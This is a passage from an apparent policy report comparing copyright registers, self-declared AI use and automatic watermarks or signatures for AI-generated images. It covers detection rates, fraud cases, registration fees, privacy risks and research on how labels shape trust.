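A viewer who sees no label can still upload the picture to a detector, but has to guess which company's detector to use. EBU (2026), the association of Europe's public broadcasters, reviewed the available tools in the summer of 2026. Google, OpenAI, Meta and TikTok each had a detector designed mainly for content from its own generators. OpenAI's detector accepted still images and sound but not video, so journalists were trying it on screenshots of videos. Google's detector failed to recognise a Google AI picture that had been photographed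 on a screen.

In August 2026, Indicator and the human rights organisation WITNESS looked for public detectors from 13 companies whose tools were popular enough to come under California's law, and found six. Only one of the six recognised every test image from its own company's generator. They searched within days of the legal deadline, so some of the missing detectors may have been released since.

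Checking for marks is becoming easier in one respect. Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues found SynthID in Runway's output as well as Google's and OpenAI's, so a single check through Gemini can cover three large generators. A teacher looking into the flooded harbour would still need to try Meta's and TikTok's tools separately, and could not check for a mark from a generator that has no public detector.

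### Multiplying the steps

Losses at each step add up quickly. Suppose that generators mark 60% of AI pictures, that 70% of the marked pictures still have a readable mark when someone posts them, and that platforms display a label on 50% of those. The share of AI pictures that reach viewers with a label is

0.60 × 0.70 × 0.50 = 0.21

Out of 1,000 AI pictures, 600 start with a mark, 420 still have it at upload, and 210 get a label. The other 790 look like any other unlabelled picture, even though at least half of the pictures that reached each step got through it.

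These numbers are only illustrative, but they show where improvements would help most. The result would rise from 21% to 35% if every generator marked everything, to 30% if every mark survived, and to 42% if platforms labelled every marked picture they received. Raising all three rates to 90% would give 73%, more than any single fix could achieve.

A more current estimate uses the September test, in which about 88% of uploads had a machine-readable mark and platforms labelled 65% of those. If 70% of marks survive until the upload, as assumed before, about 40% of AI content would be labelled (0.88 × 0.70 × 0.65). The survival rate is the weakest part of this estimate, because nobody has measured how many pictures pass through a screenshot, a messaging app or another platform before someone posts them. The 88% is also too high for AI content in general, since it comes from ten popular tools.

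Multiplying the rates is valid only if each one describes the pictures that passed the previous step. For example, the 38% of generators from the 2025 study can't be multiplied by Indicator's labelling rates, because Indicator deliberately used generators from three big companies. The average also doesn't show the large differences between users. Someone who posts straight from Gemini has a good chance of getting a label, while someone who uses an app that adds no mark has almost none.

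### What the companies count

Companies prefer to publish totals. Google, for example, reports more than ten billion watermarked images and video frames. According to Make Influence, a marketing company, TikTok says it has labelled over three billion videos as AI-generated.

These totals show that the systems work at scale. But Google's total counts marks at the first step, not how many viewers saw a label. It also counts frames, so one short video can add hundreds. TikTok's total combines automatic labels with those added by creators. Three billion labels would leave about 330 million AI videos unlabelled if TikTok had labelled 90% of them, and seven billion if it had labelled 30%.

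TikTok had earlier told EU regulators that it labelled more than four million AI videos within a year. AI Forensics cites that total in an investigation that found about half of TikTok's AI content unlabelled and only one label from the platform itself. The total and the findings can both be accurate, because a count of labelled videos doesn't measure the share of AI videos that are labelled.

Official records don't contain the missing rate either. Large platforms must report their moderation decisions to a public EU database, but Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues found no way to filter it for AI labels on the four platforms they studied. Instagram's entries do identify synthetic media, but nearly all the entries that do so are for posts that Instagram removed or demoted.

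A platform could publish a useful labeling rate without finding every AI video. Each month, it could upload a few thousand marked files from each major generator, including some that had been cropped or reposted, and report what share got a label that viewers could see without clicking.

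## How is each system cheated?

Many of the missing declarations and lost marks described so far are probably accidents. Someone who means to deceive can stay out of the system, put a false claim into it, remove a true record or forge a false one. People who cheat a copyright register usually want to be in it because a copyright record can earn money, while people who cheat AI marking usually want no record, since a record of AI use is more often a nuisance to whoever made the content.

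### Claiming works that nobody owns

A publisher can print a copyright notice on an old text that anyone may copy, and an archive can claim copyright in everything it holds. People then pay for permission they don't need. Mazzone's *Copyfraud*, a law review article, argues that US law encourages these false claims. The Copyright Act sets no civil penalty for falsely claiming a public-domain work, and it offers no remedy to people who paid needlessly or gave up on a lawful use. Mazzone puts the number of affected works in the millions, though nobody has counted them.

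It is a crime to use a false copyright notice to defraud people and, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Protection Of Copyright Notices*, to distribute or import copies that carry one. But prosecutions are extremely rare and the fine is at most $2,500, whereas someone who infringes a real copyright can owe up to $150,000 per work. The nineteenth-century rule was better designed because it gave part of the penalty to whoever brought the case, so strangers had a reason to look for false notices. Mazzone's proposal to let private parties sue would restore some of that incentive.

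Registration can also make a weak claim look strong. *Court confirms legal status of Happy Birthday to You!* (Loomis, 2016) describes how Warner/Chappell Music and an affiliate relied on a 1935 registration to collect millions of dollars over several decades from people who used the song in films and television. Spicer (2015) reports that the entry didn't name the Hill sisters, who usually get the credit for the song, and described an "arrangement as easy piano solo, with text". The judge remarked that pianos do not sing. After the judge declared the copyright invalid in 2015, the company agreed to return up to $14 million (UPI, 2016).

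Warner/Chappell may have believed its copyright claim. The evidence against it was in a public register for 80 years, but some users had paid only a few hundred dollars, far less than a lawsuit costs, so they had little financial reason to sue.

### False ownership claims on YouTube

YouTube's Content ID is a fingerprint registry for copyright. Approved owners supply reference files, and software compares them with uploaded videos. When it finds a match, the owner can block the video or take its advertising revenue.

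TorrentFreak's *YouTube Processed 2.5 Billion Content ID Copyright Claims in 2025* reports that only 4,454 copyright owners used Content ID that year, and they made 2,502,941,368 claims. They took the revenue in over 90% of cases. Uploaders disputed 12.8 million claims (0.51%) and won 67% of those disputes, so they overturned about one claim in 290.

This isn't the rate of false claims. Uploaders also win if the claimant doesn't reply within 30 days, so some of the claims they overturned may have been valid. More importantly, many uploaders never dispute a claim, because they don't understand it or their video earns nothing. If 2% of the claims, or 50 million, were wrong, uploaders would have overturned about one in six of them.

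Some wrong claims are mistakes rather than fraud. In its transparency report for the second half of 2023, YouTube describes a news channel that supplied a reference file containing NASA's public-domain footage of a Mars rover. The channel then claimed other people's copies of the footage, including NASA's own. A single bad reference file can affect thousands of videos. Software can detect that two recordings match but can't determine who made them, and YouTube says it is in no position to decide who owns a work.

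YouTube's main defence against false ownership claims is to restrict access to its removal tools. Anyone can request a video's removal through a public web form, and reviewers judged 6.17% of those requests likely to be false. The rate was 0.96% for a tool with more limited access and 0.00% for one meant for large companies. These figures leave out any false claims that reviewers mistook for valid ones.

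The largest known fraud on Content ID got past the rule that only approved members can use it. Two men claimed more than 50,000 songs they didn't own and received about $23.4 million, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *MediaMuv L.L.C. Principal Guilty of Stealing Millions in Music Royalties* (2023). TorrentFreak's *‘Lead’ YouTube Content ID Scammer Sentenced to 46 Months in Prison* explains that their company wasn't an approved member but worked through a trusted intermediary that was. They sometimes backed up their claims with forged declarations from artists, according to the indictment described in TorrentFreak's *U.S. Indicts Two Men for Running a $20 Million YouTube Content ID* (2021).

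The scheme ran from 2017 to at least April 2021. It brought in less than $470 a song on average, and it may have lasted so long because few musicians would notice losing that much or hire a lawyer over it. One of the men got 70 months in prison and the other 46. Hundreds of artists eventually came forward, and the court ordered $3.3 million in restitution, about 14% of the proceeds.

A small false claim can be just as hard for one person to fight. Gault (2026), in *How an AI Content Mill Put a Real Musician Through Copyright Hell*, reports that Samantha Shokin's recording of a Bulgarian folk song disappeared from YouTube in October after Media Nov Records, a company that runs about 500 channels of AI-generated videos, filed a copyright strike against it. Nobody owns the song, but the recording was Shokin's own. YouTube rejected both of her counterclaims. Media Nov dropped the claim within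 minutes of an email from Gault's publication, 404 Media, according to Novaknown's *YouTube Pulled a Musician's Song on an AI Content Mill's Automated Claim* (2026).

Shokin's experience with the counterclaims wasn't unusual. YouTube forwarded only 21% of the counter-notices it received about removals in late 2023. It turned down 76% because they didn't meet the legal requirements or didn't explain the uploader's right to the material. When YouTube accepts one party's paperwork and rejects the other's, the result for the uploader is much the same as a ruling on ownership, even if YouTube doesn't make one.

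### Hiding AI material from the Copyright Office

An applicant who conceals AI use also makes a false claim, because the registration then covers material that no human wrote or drew. The US Copyright Office could easily miss this. *When Registering Works Incorporating AI-Generated Material, It Pays to Be Truthful* (Chauvet and Mottahed, 2025) explains that the Office generally accepts the facts in an application unless they are implausible or conflict with something already known, and that it doesn't usually investigate.

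The illustrator could cheat by registering the picture of the flooded harbour without mentioning ChatGPT. The specialist at the Office sees only a form and a finished picture, and can't tell from them whether the illustrator or ChatGPT painted the water. Looking harder wouldn't help much, because the evidence is in the illustrator's chat history and drafts, which the Office doesn't ask for.

In the best-known case, the Office registered a comic book, *Zarya of the Dawn*, and then learned by chance from social media that its author had made the images with AI. In February 2023 it cancelled the registration and issued a narrower one, which covered the text and the author's selection and arrangement of the material, but not the images. The author had talked publicly about using AI, so an applicant could avoid being discovered this way by keeping quiet.

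The other person likely to discover a false application is someone the applicant sues. A defendant accused of copying the harbour picture has good reason to ask how the illustrator made it, and can use the lawsuit to demand records. If the defendant alleges that the applicant knowingly gave false information, the court must ask the head of the Copyright Office whether the truth would have led to a refusal. If so, the registration may not support the lawsuit. This rule applies only if the applicant actually knew the information was wrong, so it doesn't cover an honest misunderstanding. Lying in an application is also a crime, again with a maximum fine of $2,500.

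These penalties protect defendants rather than the public. Most registered works never reach court, so nobody looks for most concealed AI use. Automatic marks could help, because the Office could run the deposited copy through AI companies' detectors. That would catch an applicant who submitted ChatGPT's file unchanged, but perhaps not one who had reworked it heavily.

### Using a generator that leaves no mark

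A person who wants an unmarked AI picture doesn't have to remove anything. They can use a generator that never adds a mark.

Models with downloadable weights let people make unmarked pictures even if every large company obeys the law. The weights are the numbers a model learned in training, and anyone who has them can run the model on their own computer. The pictures then never pass through a company's server, where a system like SynthID would add the mark, and the user can often switch off any marking software that came with the model.

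Susser and colleagues point out that watermarking depends on the provider's cooperation, and that critics see self-hosted models and providers that opt out as a basic gap. Building the mark into the weights would make it harder to avoid, but people can retrain a model they have downloaded, and the developer can't recall their copies.

Running a model at home takes some skill and a fairly powerful machine, which would put off most casual users. But a small app can run the model for them, and most of the generators of this kind that Rijsbosch and colleagues tested added no mark. Someone can therefore avoid marking without knowing it.

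Software can look for other traces of AI in these pictures and videos. Nvidia has a video detector that doesn't need a watermark and isn't limited to one company's generators. EBU got mixed results when it tried the demonstration version.

### Removing a watermark

Metadata gives almost no protection against deliberate cheating because, according to Gowal and colleagues, removing it is trivial. Watermarks are harder to remove, but the high detection rates in companies' tests can be misleading, because those tests mostly measure whether watermarks survive changes that weren't meant to remove them.

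Let *m*(*τ*) be the chance that a detector misses a marked picture after an edit *τ*. A test of everyday robustness and a test of security then measure different things:

everyday robustness: the average of *m*(*τ*) over common edits

security: the maximum of *m*(*τ*) over every edit that leaves the picture usable

A random test can easily miss a weakness that would let someone remove every mark. SynthID-O found 99.98% of marked pictures in Google's random test, but a detector that always failed after two particular edits out of 10,000, and never after the others, would get the same score. Anyone who discovered one of those two edits could remove every mark. SynthID-O may have no such weakness, but its score does not rule one out.

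Cao and colleagues surveyed the research on image watermarks and found that many existing methods withstand basic distortions but fail against deliberate attacks. Removal rates depend on the method and on what the attacker has, such as a copy of the detector or the chance to query it many times. Gowal and colleagues, who have more reason than most to be optimistic, call watermarking that resists deliberate attack an "extremely challenging problem".

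EBU notes that people have published tools that they say remove SynthID. Whether or not these tools work, they show how quickly removal could become easier. The first person to defeat a watermark may need expertise and weeks of work, but everyone afterwards needs only the software. A company can change the watermark in its new pictures, but the old mark stays in the billions already in circulation.

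### Forging a mark or a signature

A forged AI mark makes a real picture look synthetic. Someone embarrassed by a genuine photograph of a flood could add one to get the photograph dismissed as fake. Even a mark that is very hard to erase can be easy to forge, and Cao and colleagues treat resistance to forgery as separate from resistance to removal. They warn that attackers can copy a company's valid watermark onto content the company never produced.

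The risk of forgery also grows as more companies share a watermark, because anyone who has the software that adds the mark can add it to anything. Gowal and colleagues suggest giving that software only to trusted customers. YouTube restricts Content ID in a similar way, and both systems are vulnerable if a trusted party is careless.

A misapplied camera signature does the opposite and makes a synthetic picture look real. In August 2025 Nikon released software that let its Z6 III camera sign photographs with Content Credentials. Eight days later the company confirmed a flaw that the photographer Adam Horshack had found. PetaPixel's *Nikon Can’t Fully Solve the Z6 III’s C2PA Problems Alone* (2025) reports that Horshack later got the camera to sign an AI-generated picture of a pug flying an aeroplane. He did this without breaking the cryptography, because the camera itself applied a genuine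 signature to a picture it had not taken.

Nikon suspended the service and revoked every certificate it had issued for the feature. That also cancelled the proof attached to honest photographers' pictures, because checking software couldn't tell them from any fakes. But the available checking tools kept accepting Horshack's pictures unless the user changed a setting to make them look for revoked certificates. Cameras that already had a certificate could also keep signing pictures until their owners next connected them to Nikon's online service.

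Horshack told Nikon's customers and the public about the flaw, but a dishonest person who found it first could have kept signing fakes until someone else noticed. False entries in a copyright register usually harm one owner at a time, whereas a flaw in a camera or a stolen signing key casts doubt on everything the device or company has signed.

### What the companies' detectors missed

A mark also fails if nobody can read it. Indicator's *AI generators are now required to offer detection tools* reports that Indicator and WITNESS looked for 13 companies' detectors in August 2026, found six, and ran 243 tests on them. Indicator said it had fooled all but one of the detectors.

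A detector counted as fooled whether it missed one image or most of them, so "all but one" doesn't give a typical error rate and may sound worse than it is. The result does show that the companies' detectors made mistakes on their own companies' images, which should be easier for them to identify than anyone else's. Seven companies had no detector, so the public couldn't have confirmed their marks even if the marks had survived intact, and a cheat had no need to remove them.

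### The case for imperfect marks

Supporters of watermarking accept most of these criticisms. Gowal and colleagues say perfect security is impossible, so they tried to make the most important attacks difficult and expensive. Susser and colleagues likewise ask only that removing a watermark take some effort.

This is a reasonable aim, because most people who fail to disclose AI use aren't determined to cheat. An automatic mark would cover the TikTok creators who mention AI in a hashtag but leave off the label, and they wouldn't have to do anything. It would also cover someone who posts a fake flood scene on impulse and wouldn't take the time to learn how to hide that it was made with AI.

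A mark also makes it harder for uploaders to claim they forgot to disclose that a picture is AI-generated. Under self-declaration, an empty box on an upload form could be a lie or an oversight. If the generator's records show that it marked a picture, and the posted copy has lost a watermark that normally survives posting, somebody may have removed it deliberately. This is only a clue, since heavy editing can destroy a watermark by accident.

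Marking is a weaker defence where a few people do most of the harm. A fraudster who impersonates a company director, or a government that fabricates an atrocity, can make the effort to evade it. Marks will probably reduce the amount of undisclosed AI content much more than they reduce the damage done by the most skilful deceivers. Investigators would still have fewer unlabelled items to examine.

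### Which kind of cheating is cheapest?

The table compares what each kind of cheating takes.

| | Ownership registers | Self-declaration of AI use | Automatic AI marks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staying out | Easy, but the owner gives up the benefits | Leave the box empty | Choose a generator that adds no mark |
| Making a false claim | Fill in a form, and sometimes gain access through an intermediary | State that a person made the work | Difficult for the user, because the tool makes the claim |
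| Removing a true record | Difficult for outsiders, because the register keeps its own copy | Repost the work somewhere else | Trivial for metadata, harder for watermarks |
| Forging a record | Invent supporting documents | No forgery needed | Find a flaw in the tool, or obtain its key or marking software |

The easiest way to cheat an ownership register is to make a false claim. The true owner is in the best position to detect it, if they hear about it and enough money is at stake to justify a dispute. Works in the public domain have no owner, so false claims over them can last for decades.

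People can cheat self-declaration with no effort by not disclosing that they used AI. The company that ran the generator could often show that AI was used, if it kept records and somebody asked, but journals, platforms and the Copyright Office usually have only the finished work.

The easiest way to cheat automatic marking is to use a generator that doesn't mark its output. No provider's detector can catch this content because it has no mark to detect. It can only be identified by classifiers, which make mistakes, or by people who investigate it by other means, such as checking whether a harbour it depicts exists.

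A false claim in a register leaves a record that investigators can use. Content ID's records tied MediaMuv to the songs it had claimed and the money it had received, and the 1935 copyright entry helped to defeat the claim to "Happy Birthday". Somebody who uses an unmarked generator leaves no such record, so a penalty for evading AI marks will be much harder to enforce than one for lying in a register.

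## Who pays, and how do small actors fare?

Registration costs money each time somebody files a work or a batch of works, so it is hardest on people who produce a lot. Automatic marking is mostly a one-time cost for each tool, however many pictures people make with it, and toolmakers with few customers find that cost hardest to bear.

### What registration costs

The US Copyright Office charges $65 for a standard online application, whatever the type of work. According to the Office's *Alternative Fee Structures for Registration* (2026), processing an application costs $83 on average for a film and $147 for a literary work. Taxpayers cover much of the difference. Fees paid for about 60% of the Office's expenses from 2009 to 2018, but only 41% in fiscal 2024.

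In March 2026 the U.S. Copyright Office proposed raising its fees by 43% on average. It received 81 comments, many expressing concern for individual creators and small businesses, and reduced several of the increases. The revised proposal, *Proposed Schedule and Analysis of Copyright Fees* (2026), went to Congress in July. The Office published the final rule on 18 November, and the new fees will take effect on 5 January 2027, according to the Authors Guild's *Copyright Office Increases Fees in 2027* (2026).

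Bureaucracy Times' *Federal Register Watch* (2026) reports that the standard fee will then be $85. A film producer will pay about $2 more than the average cost of processing a film, while a novelist will still pay $62 less than the average for a book.

The illustrator who wants to register the picture of the flooded harbour can pay less, because the Office has a $45 application for a single work by one author who owns all the rights. The Office wanted to abolish this application because many applicants misunderstood who could use it. After authors objected, the Office kept it and set the new fee at $55, but doesn't expect to include it in the registration system it is building.

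Copyright owners also contribute copies of their work. In fiscal 2025 the Office transferred material worth about $57.8 million to the Library of Congress, more than the roughly $51 million a year it expects to collect under the new fees. Copyright Alliance (2026), an advocacy group for copyright owners, argues that the Office should consider this contribution when it calculates costs. That seems fair for copies submitted with registrations, but some of the material comes from a separate duty to deposit published works, which applies whether or not the owner registers them.

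### Why fees weigh most on photographers

A novelist who finishes one book a year pays at most $65 to register it. A photographer who takes 3,000 pictures worth keeping in that year would pay $195,000 at the same rate if they had to register each one separately.

Group registration makes this affordable. A photographer can put up to 750 pictures in one application, which costs $55 now and $85 from January. Registering all 3,000 pictures would take four applications, for a total of $220 now (about seven cents a picture) or $340 under the new fees (about 11 cents a picture).

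But few photographers can wait until they have 750 pictures. To be sure of qualifying for statutory damages, a photographer needs to file at least every three months. Published and unpublished pictures also need separate applications, which makes eight a year. Under the new fees, those would cost $680, or about 23 cents a picture. Someone who publishes only 40 pictures in three months would pay more than $2 for each. The Office plans to let photographers combine published and unpublished pictures in its new system, which would halve the number of applications.

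Musicians get less help. Someone who writes and records a ten-song album can register the songs as one group and the recordings as another, for $65 per group. From January, registering the songs will cost $85 and the recordings $130, raising the total from $130 to $215, or $21.50 a song. The Office had proposed $130 for the songs too, but lowered it after songwriters complained. One of them, Shelby Scott, wrote that creators go unprotected because "the cost of protecting them becomes harder to justify or sustain."

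Besides paying the fee, a copyright applicant has to prepare the copies and fill in the details, which the U.S. Copyright Office says account for most of the trouble of applying. The Office also cites a survey of intellectual property lawyers who charged a median of $525 to prepare and file one application, about eight times the current fee.

### How many filings a higher fee prevents

Landes and Posner estimated how registrations responded to inflation-adjusted fees between 1910 and 2000. They found an elasticity of about −0.20, so a 25% increase in the fee would reduce registrations by roughly 5%. Renewals were about as sensitive, with a 10% increase in the fee reducing them by 2.2%.

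The same elasticity gives a rough forecast for the increase from $65 to $85:

new registrations ÷ old registrations = (85 ÷ 65)^(−0.20) ≈ 0.95

Registrations would fall by about 5%. If every fee rose by the same proportion, that would mean about 22,000 fewer a year at the fiscal 2025 level. The Office would still collect more money, because 95% of the filings at $85 bring in about 24% more than all of them at $65. Under the formula, registrations for groups of photographs, where the fee rises by more than half, would fall by about 8%.

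This forecast probably makes the new fee look worse than it is compared with 2020, when the Office last raised its fees. Copyright Alliance cites the Office's estimate that prices have risen 23% since then, so $65 in 2020 is about $80 in today's money. The new fee mostly offsets several years in which registration became cheaper in real terms.

The Copyright Alliance nevertheless suspects that the 2020 fee increase discouraged people from registering. Registrations fell 24%, from 547,837 in 2019 to 415,780 in 2025. At an elasticity of −0.20, a drop that large would require the fee to roughly quadruple, and the fee was already $30 in 2000. The pandemic explains some of the initial fall. The Office has also introduced five new kinds of group registration since 2020, so fewer registrations could cover as many works as before.

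Creators say cost matters a lot. In a Copyright Alliance survey of more than 500 creators of all kinds, 44% had not applied to register anything in the past five years. Of those, 40% said registration was too expensive, 31% said it was too complicated or confusing, and 23% said it wasn't worth it because they couldn't afford to sue anyway. About 18% of all respondents, then, had not applied and gave expense as a reason. The share could be quite different for photographers or musicians alone, and the group ran the survey while campaigning against higher fees.

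At least 77% of the creators in the survey who had filed recently also said they would file less often after a $20 increase. This doesn't necessarily contradict Landes and Posner, because registrations would fall by only about 5% if each of those creators filed 7% less. People who oppose a fee increase also have a reason to exaggerate their response to it, so the historical estimate seems a better guide to the total drop in registrations.

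### Do filing rules hurt individuals more than companies?

Ginsburg argues that penalties for not filing fall mainly on individual creators, who are less likely than companies to have staff who know the rules and track deadlines. Oliar and Matich found that most users of preregistration were individuals and small businesses, which seems to be evidence against this.

However, the number of filings doesn't show who benefited. Most of these works apparently never received the full registration that has to follow, so many small users may have paid $115 for nothing. The study shows that individuals will file when they think filing will protect them. It doesn't show that they can manage a two-step procedure as well as a film studio can, and on that point it supports Ginsburg.

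Individuals may also get less from an ordinary copyright registration, because most of its benefits help only people who can sue or credibly threaten to. The United States now has a small-claims tribunal for copyright, the Copyright Claims Board, but the Copyright Alliance says creators don't consider it reason enough to register.

Companies seem less sensitive to fees. Copyright Alliance reports that property-listing services, which register large databases of homes for sale, filed 10% to 15% fewer registrations after their fee rose by 488%. Based on Landes and Posner's elasticity, the expected fall would be about 30%. The group cites this as evidence against higher fees, but such a small drop supports the Office's decision to raise more money from the services that companies use most. The fee for an update to a database of photographs will go from $250 to $700, which is more than the Office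 spends on processing it.

Because the Office sets these fees by type of filing, small filers can pay as much as large ones. Registering a month of updates to a news website will cost $275 instead of $95, whether the publisher is a national newspaper or a struggling local one. The Office had first proposed $350. The fee for recording a copyright transfer online will rise from $95 to $215, which the Office justifies by saying that most people who record transfers this way work for companies. Recording is voluntary and already patchy, so the higher fee could make the register a worse guide to who owns a work. Buyers would also have to pay it under Ginsburg's proposal to make transfers valid only if they record them.

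The U.S. Copyright Office is considering discounts for individuals or small businesses. The U.S. patent office already gives them discounts of 60% to 80%, but in a 2025 study, Gaétan de Rassenfosse and Adam Jaffe found that these had no measurable effect on how many patents small businesses sought. The Copyright Office suggests that copyright might be different, because patent fees are a small share of the total cost of a patent once lawyers' bills are included.

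That argument works only for people who register their own copyrights. For those who use a lawyer, the $65 fee is about 11% of a typical $590 bill. For a simple patent application, the full fees of $2,000 come on top of the lawyer's median charge of $8,000, making them about 20% of the total cost. A discount would probably help a photographer who files alone but do little for one who hires a lawyer.

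Some creators have asked instead for a subscription, with a flat annual price for many applications. The Office replies that each standard application costs it between $83 and $194 to examine, so people who register one or two works a year would subsidize heavy users, including large companies.

### Who pays for automatic marks?

The illustrator pays nothing extra when ChatGPT marks the harbour picture. OpenAI pays for the marking and can spread the cost over all its customers.

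A company that wants to mark its output needs a signing certificate, and has to get its product through C2PA's vetting to join the trust list. It must build or license a watermark, test whether the mark survives ordinary edits, and run a detector for as long as people need to check its pictures. Most of these costs hardly change with the number of pictures. If *F* is the fixed cost per year, *N* is the number of pictures and *v* is the small cost of marking each one, then

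cost per picture = *F*/*N* + *v*

Suppose, for illustration, that the fixed cost is $50,000. A generator that makes a billion pictures a year would pay 0.005 cents plus *v* per picture, while a new app that makes 10,000 would pay $5 plus *v*. In practice, a large company would spend far more than $50,000, since SynthID took a research team to develop, but its cost per picture would still be tiny.

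Small companies can avoid much of this by using someone else's system. An app that gets its pictures from OpenAI receives them already marked and only has to avoid damaging the marks. Others can use Adobe's published TrustMark watermark or, like Runway, Google's SynthID. But they then depend on a much larger company, which can change its terms or restrict access to prevent forgery.

Cost is probably not the main reason so many small apps leave their pictures unmarked, since many of the apps that Rijsbosch and colleagues tested used models that come with a watermark. The apps' developers may not have known about the law, or may have thought customers preferred unmarked files.

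Marking is harder for open-source developers. If a volunteer releases a free image generator that runs on people's own computers, the program can't safely contain a private signing key, because any user could extract the key and sign anything with it. The volunteer could run a server that signs each picture, but somebody would have to pay for it, and it would create a record of when people used the program. A watermark doesn't need a server, but users can remove the code that adds it. Spending more money on marking wouldn't stop users from extracting a key or removing the watermark code.

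Image hosts also bear costs, because they have to store and transmit the bulky signed metadata, and they get little in return. Photographers who want to sign pictures as they take them need a camera that supports it. If editors begin to expect a signature, a freelancer with an older camera may have to choose between buying a new one and losing work.

Self-declaration appears to have the lowest financial cost of these systems, since it has no fee and needs no special software. But disclosure can reduce trust in the person who makes it, and this loss is likely to be greatest for people without an established reputation.

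The table shows how the costs of each design fall.

| Design | Who pays | What the cost depends on | Who finds it hardest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copyright registration | Owners and taxpayers | The number of works or batches | Photographers and others who produce a lot |
| Self-declaration | The person who discloses | The number of works, and how the audience reacts | People without an established reputation |
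| Automatic AI marks | Toolmakers, with some costs to platforms | Mostly the number of tools | Small apps and volunteer developers |
| Camera signatures | Camera makers and buyers | The number of cameras | Freelancers with older equipment |

### What the law does for small toolmakers

California's threshold of a million monthly users exempts small generators completely, so a start-up can launch an image generator without paying for a watermark or a detector.

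The exemption can still leave many pictures unmarked. If 100 apps each had 500,000 monthly users, and each user made five pictures a month, the apps could lawfully produce 250 million unmarked pictures a month under California's law. People who want an unmarked picture are also most likely to look for these apps. A threshold based on users makes sense for the requirement to run a public detector, which a small company may struggle to afford, but less sense for a watermark that the company can get free with its model.

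The EU has no such threshold, so a two-person company that offers an image generator has the same basic duty as Google. Smaller companies get some simplified measures in the code of practice and a lower cap on fines, but a lack of money doesn't exempt them from marking.

The EU's rules cover the apps that California's leave out, but national authorities would have to find and check them. The set of small apps keeps changing, some are run from outside Europe, and a two-person company can close and reopen under another name. The cheapest remedy may be to extend the marking duty to the few companies that supply the models.

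### The cost to privacy

A copyright register is useful partly because strangers can use it to find out who claims a work. That can be dangerous for someone who writes about an abusive former partner or a violent government. Authors can register anonymously or under a pseudonym, and the Copyright Office handles requests to remove personal information from its records. An author who is still worried can keep the copyright without registering, but the owner of a US work can't sue for infringement until it is registered.

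Someone who uses a generator with automatic marking usually has no such choice. A label that only marks a picture as AI-made doesn't identify anyone. But if the file also carries an identifier, as California requires, and the company logs which account made it, a court or government could demand the name behind an anonymous political cartoon. China's compulsory log of people who receive copies without a visible label creates a similar risk.

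Signed photographs can put photographers and their sources at risk. The metadata may include the time and place of a meeting with a confidential source. If a camera's certificate is unique to that camera, a photographer who publishes one signed picture under their own name and another anonymously gives investigators a way to link the two.

A large newspaper can reduce these risks by removing the sensitive details and signing the published version. A freelancer or a witness who posts directly to social media has no publisher to do this. They have to decide how much of the record to reveal, and if they remove it to protect a source, they also remove the evidence that the photograph is real.

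## What can a viewer infer when there is no mark?

Under the 1909 Copyright Act, which applied for most of the twentieth century, Americans could generally infer from a missing copyright notice that anyone was free to copy the book. People misled by an accidental omission owed no damages.

Congress weakened the rule in 1978 by letting owners keep a copyright if they registered the work within five years and made a reasonable effort to add the missing notice. The notice became optional in 1989, so readers can infer almost nothing about the copyright status of a book published since then from a missing notice.

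Readers could once infer that a book without a copyright notice had no copyright, because Congress had made that the law. Legislation can't determine whether an unmarked picture is a photograph, so a missing AI mark is only statistical evidence that the picture isn't AI-generated. The strength of that evidence depends mainly on what share of AI pictures reach viewers with a mark.

### How much a missing mark is worth

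Suppose that 30% of the pictures a teacher sees online are AI-made, that 40% of those arrive with a mark, and that no human-made picture has one. Out of 1,000 pictures, 300 are AI-made, and 180 of these have no mark. The other 700 have no mark either, so 180 of the 880 unmarked pictures, or about 20%, are AI-made. If *a* is the share of pictures that are AI-made and *m* is the share of those that arrive marked, then

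share of unmarked pictures that are AI-made = *a*(1 − *m*) / [*a*(1 − *m*) + (1 − *a*)]

Before looking for a mark, the teacher should have thought there was a 30% chance that the picture was AI-made. If 40% of AI pictures arrive marked, finding no mark lowers that chance only to about 20% (0.18/0.88). If 95% arrived marked, it would fall to about 2% (0.015/0.715). Viewers today are probably much nearer to the first case, because 40% is close to the rough estimate based on September's platform test.

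The table shows how the result changes with the amount of AI content.

| AI-made share of all pictures | None marked | 40% marked | 80% marked | 95% marked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 6% | 2% | 0.6% |
| 30% | 30% | 20% | 8% | 2% |
| 70% | 70% | 58% | 32% | 10% |

If AI pictures become the majority, even very good marking will leave a fair number of them among the unmarked ones.

The average marking rate can also mislead, because people who want to deceive choose generators that add no mark. A missing mark is therefore weakest as evidence that a picture is real for the pictures viewers most need to check. Suppose that 30% of dramatic flood pictures are deliberate fakes and only 20% of those fakes have a mark. An unmarked flood picture would then be fake about 26% of the time (0.24/0.94), even if 95% of all AI pictures had a mark.

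*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* treats the presence of signed metadata as evidence but infers nothing from its absence. This is nearly right given how often marks survive today, but it would be wrong if marks from almost every generator survived.

Young and colleagues expect that checking software will find no metadata, watermark or matching fingerprint for most files until Content Credentials are more common. Some apps also miss records that exist. For example, Google says that Google Photos can't read credentials that another company stores on a server instead of in the file.

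### Do labels make people trust unlabelled pictures more?

Psychologists have found a similar problem with fact-checking. When a site warns readers about some false headlines, they become slightly more likely to believe the headlines without a warning. Researchers call this the implied truth effect. In a 2020 study by Gordon Pennycook and others, this increase was about a third as large as the drop in belief that the warnings caused.

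AI labels seem to have a smaller effect of the same kind. For *Implied Authenticity Effect?*, Pawelczyk, Dimmery and Yan showed 877 German Instagram users 12 Instagram-style posts in April 2025, six with real news photographs and six with AI-made or AI-altered pictures. One group saw no labels, while the other two saw labels on three of the AI pictures. Everyone rated whether the event in each picture had really happened.

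A label lowered a picture's rating by about nine points on a scale of 0 to 100, or 0.27 standard deviations. When viewers saw labels on some pictures, they rated the unlabelled ones about two points higher, or 0.057 standard deviations. The 95% confidence interval for this second effect ran from 0.014 to 0.100 standard deviations, so the effect is probably real but could be tiny.

A small rise in trust in unlabelled pictures can be reasonable. Half of the twelve pictures in this experiment were AI-made. Once three of the AI pictures had labels, only three of the remaining nine were AI-made, so viewers had good reason to trust those nine more. If anything, a rise of two points is too small, although nobody had told the participants how many AI pictures would have labels. Trust rose more for real photographs (2.4 points) than for unlabelled AI pictures (1.1 points, which could easily be chance),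 but the study was too small to establish that difference.

*The Unintended Consequences of Labeling AI-Generated Media Online* reports two experiments with 11,044 people, who judged unlabelled content more authentic after seeing labels on some of the other content. *It Works When It Works* found almost no overall effect on unlabelled AI pictures. It attributes this to two effects cancelling out, because labels made unlabelled pictures look more authentic by comparison but also made people more suspicious in general.

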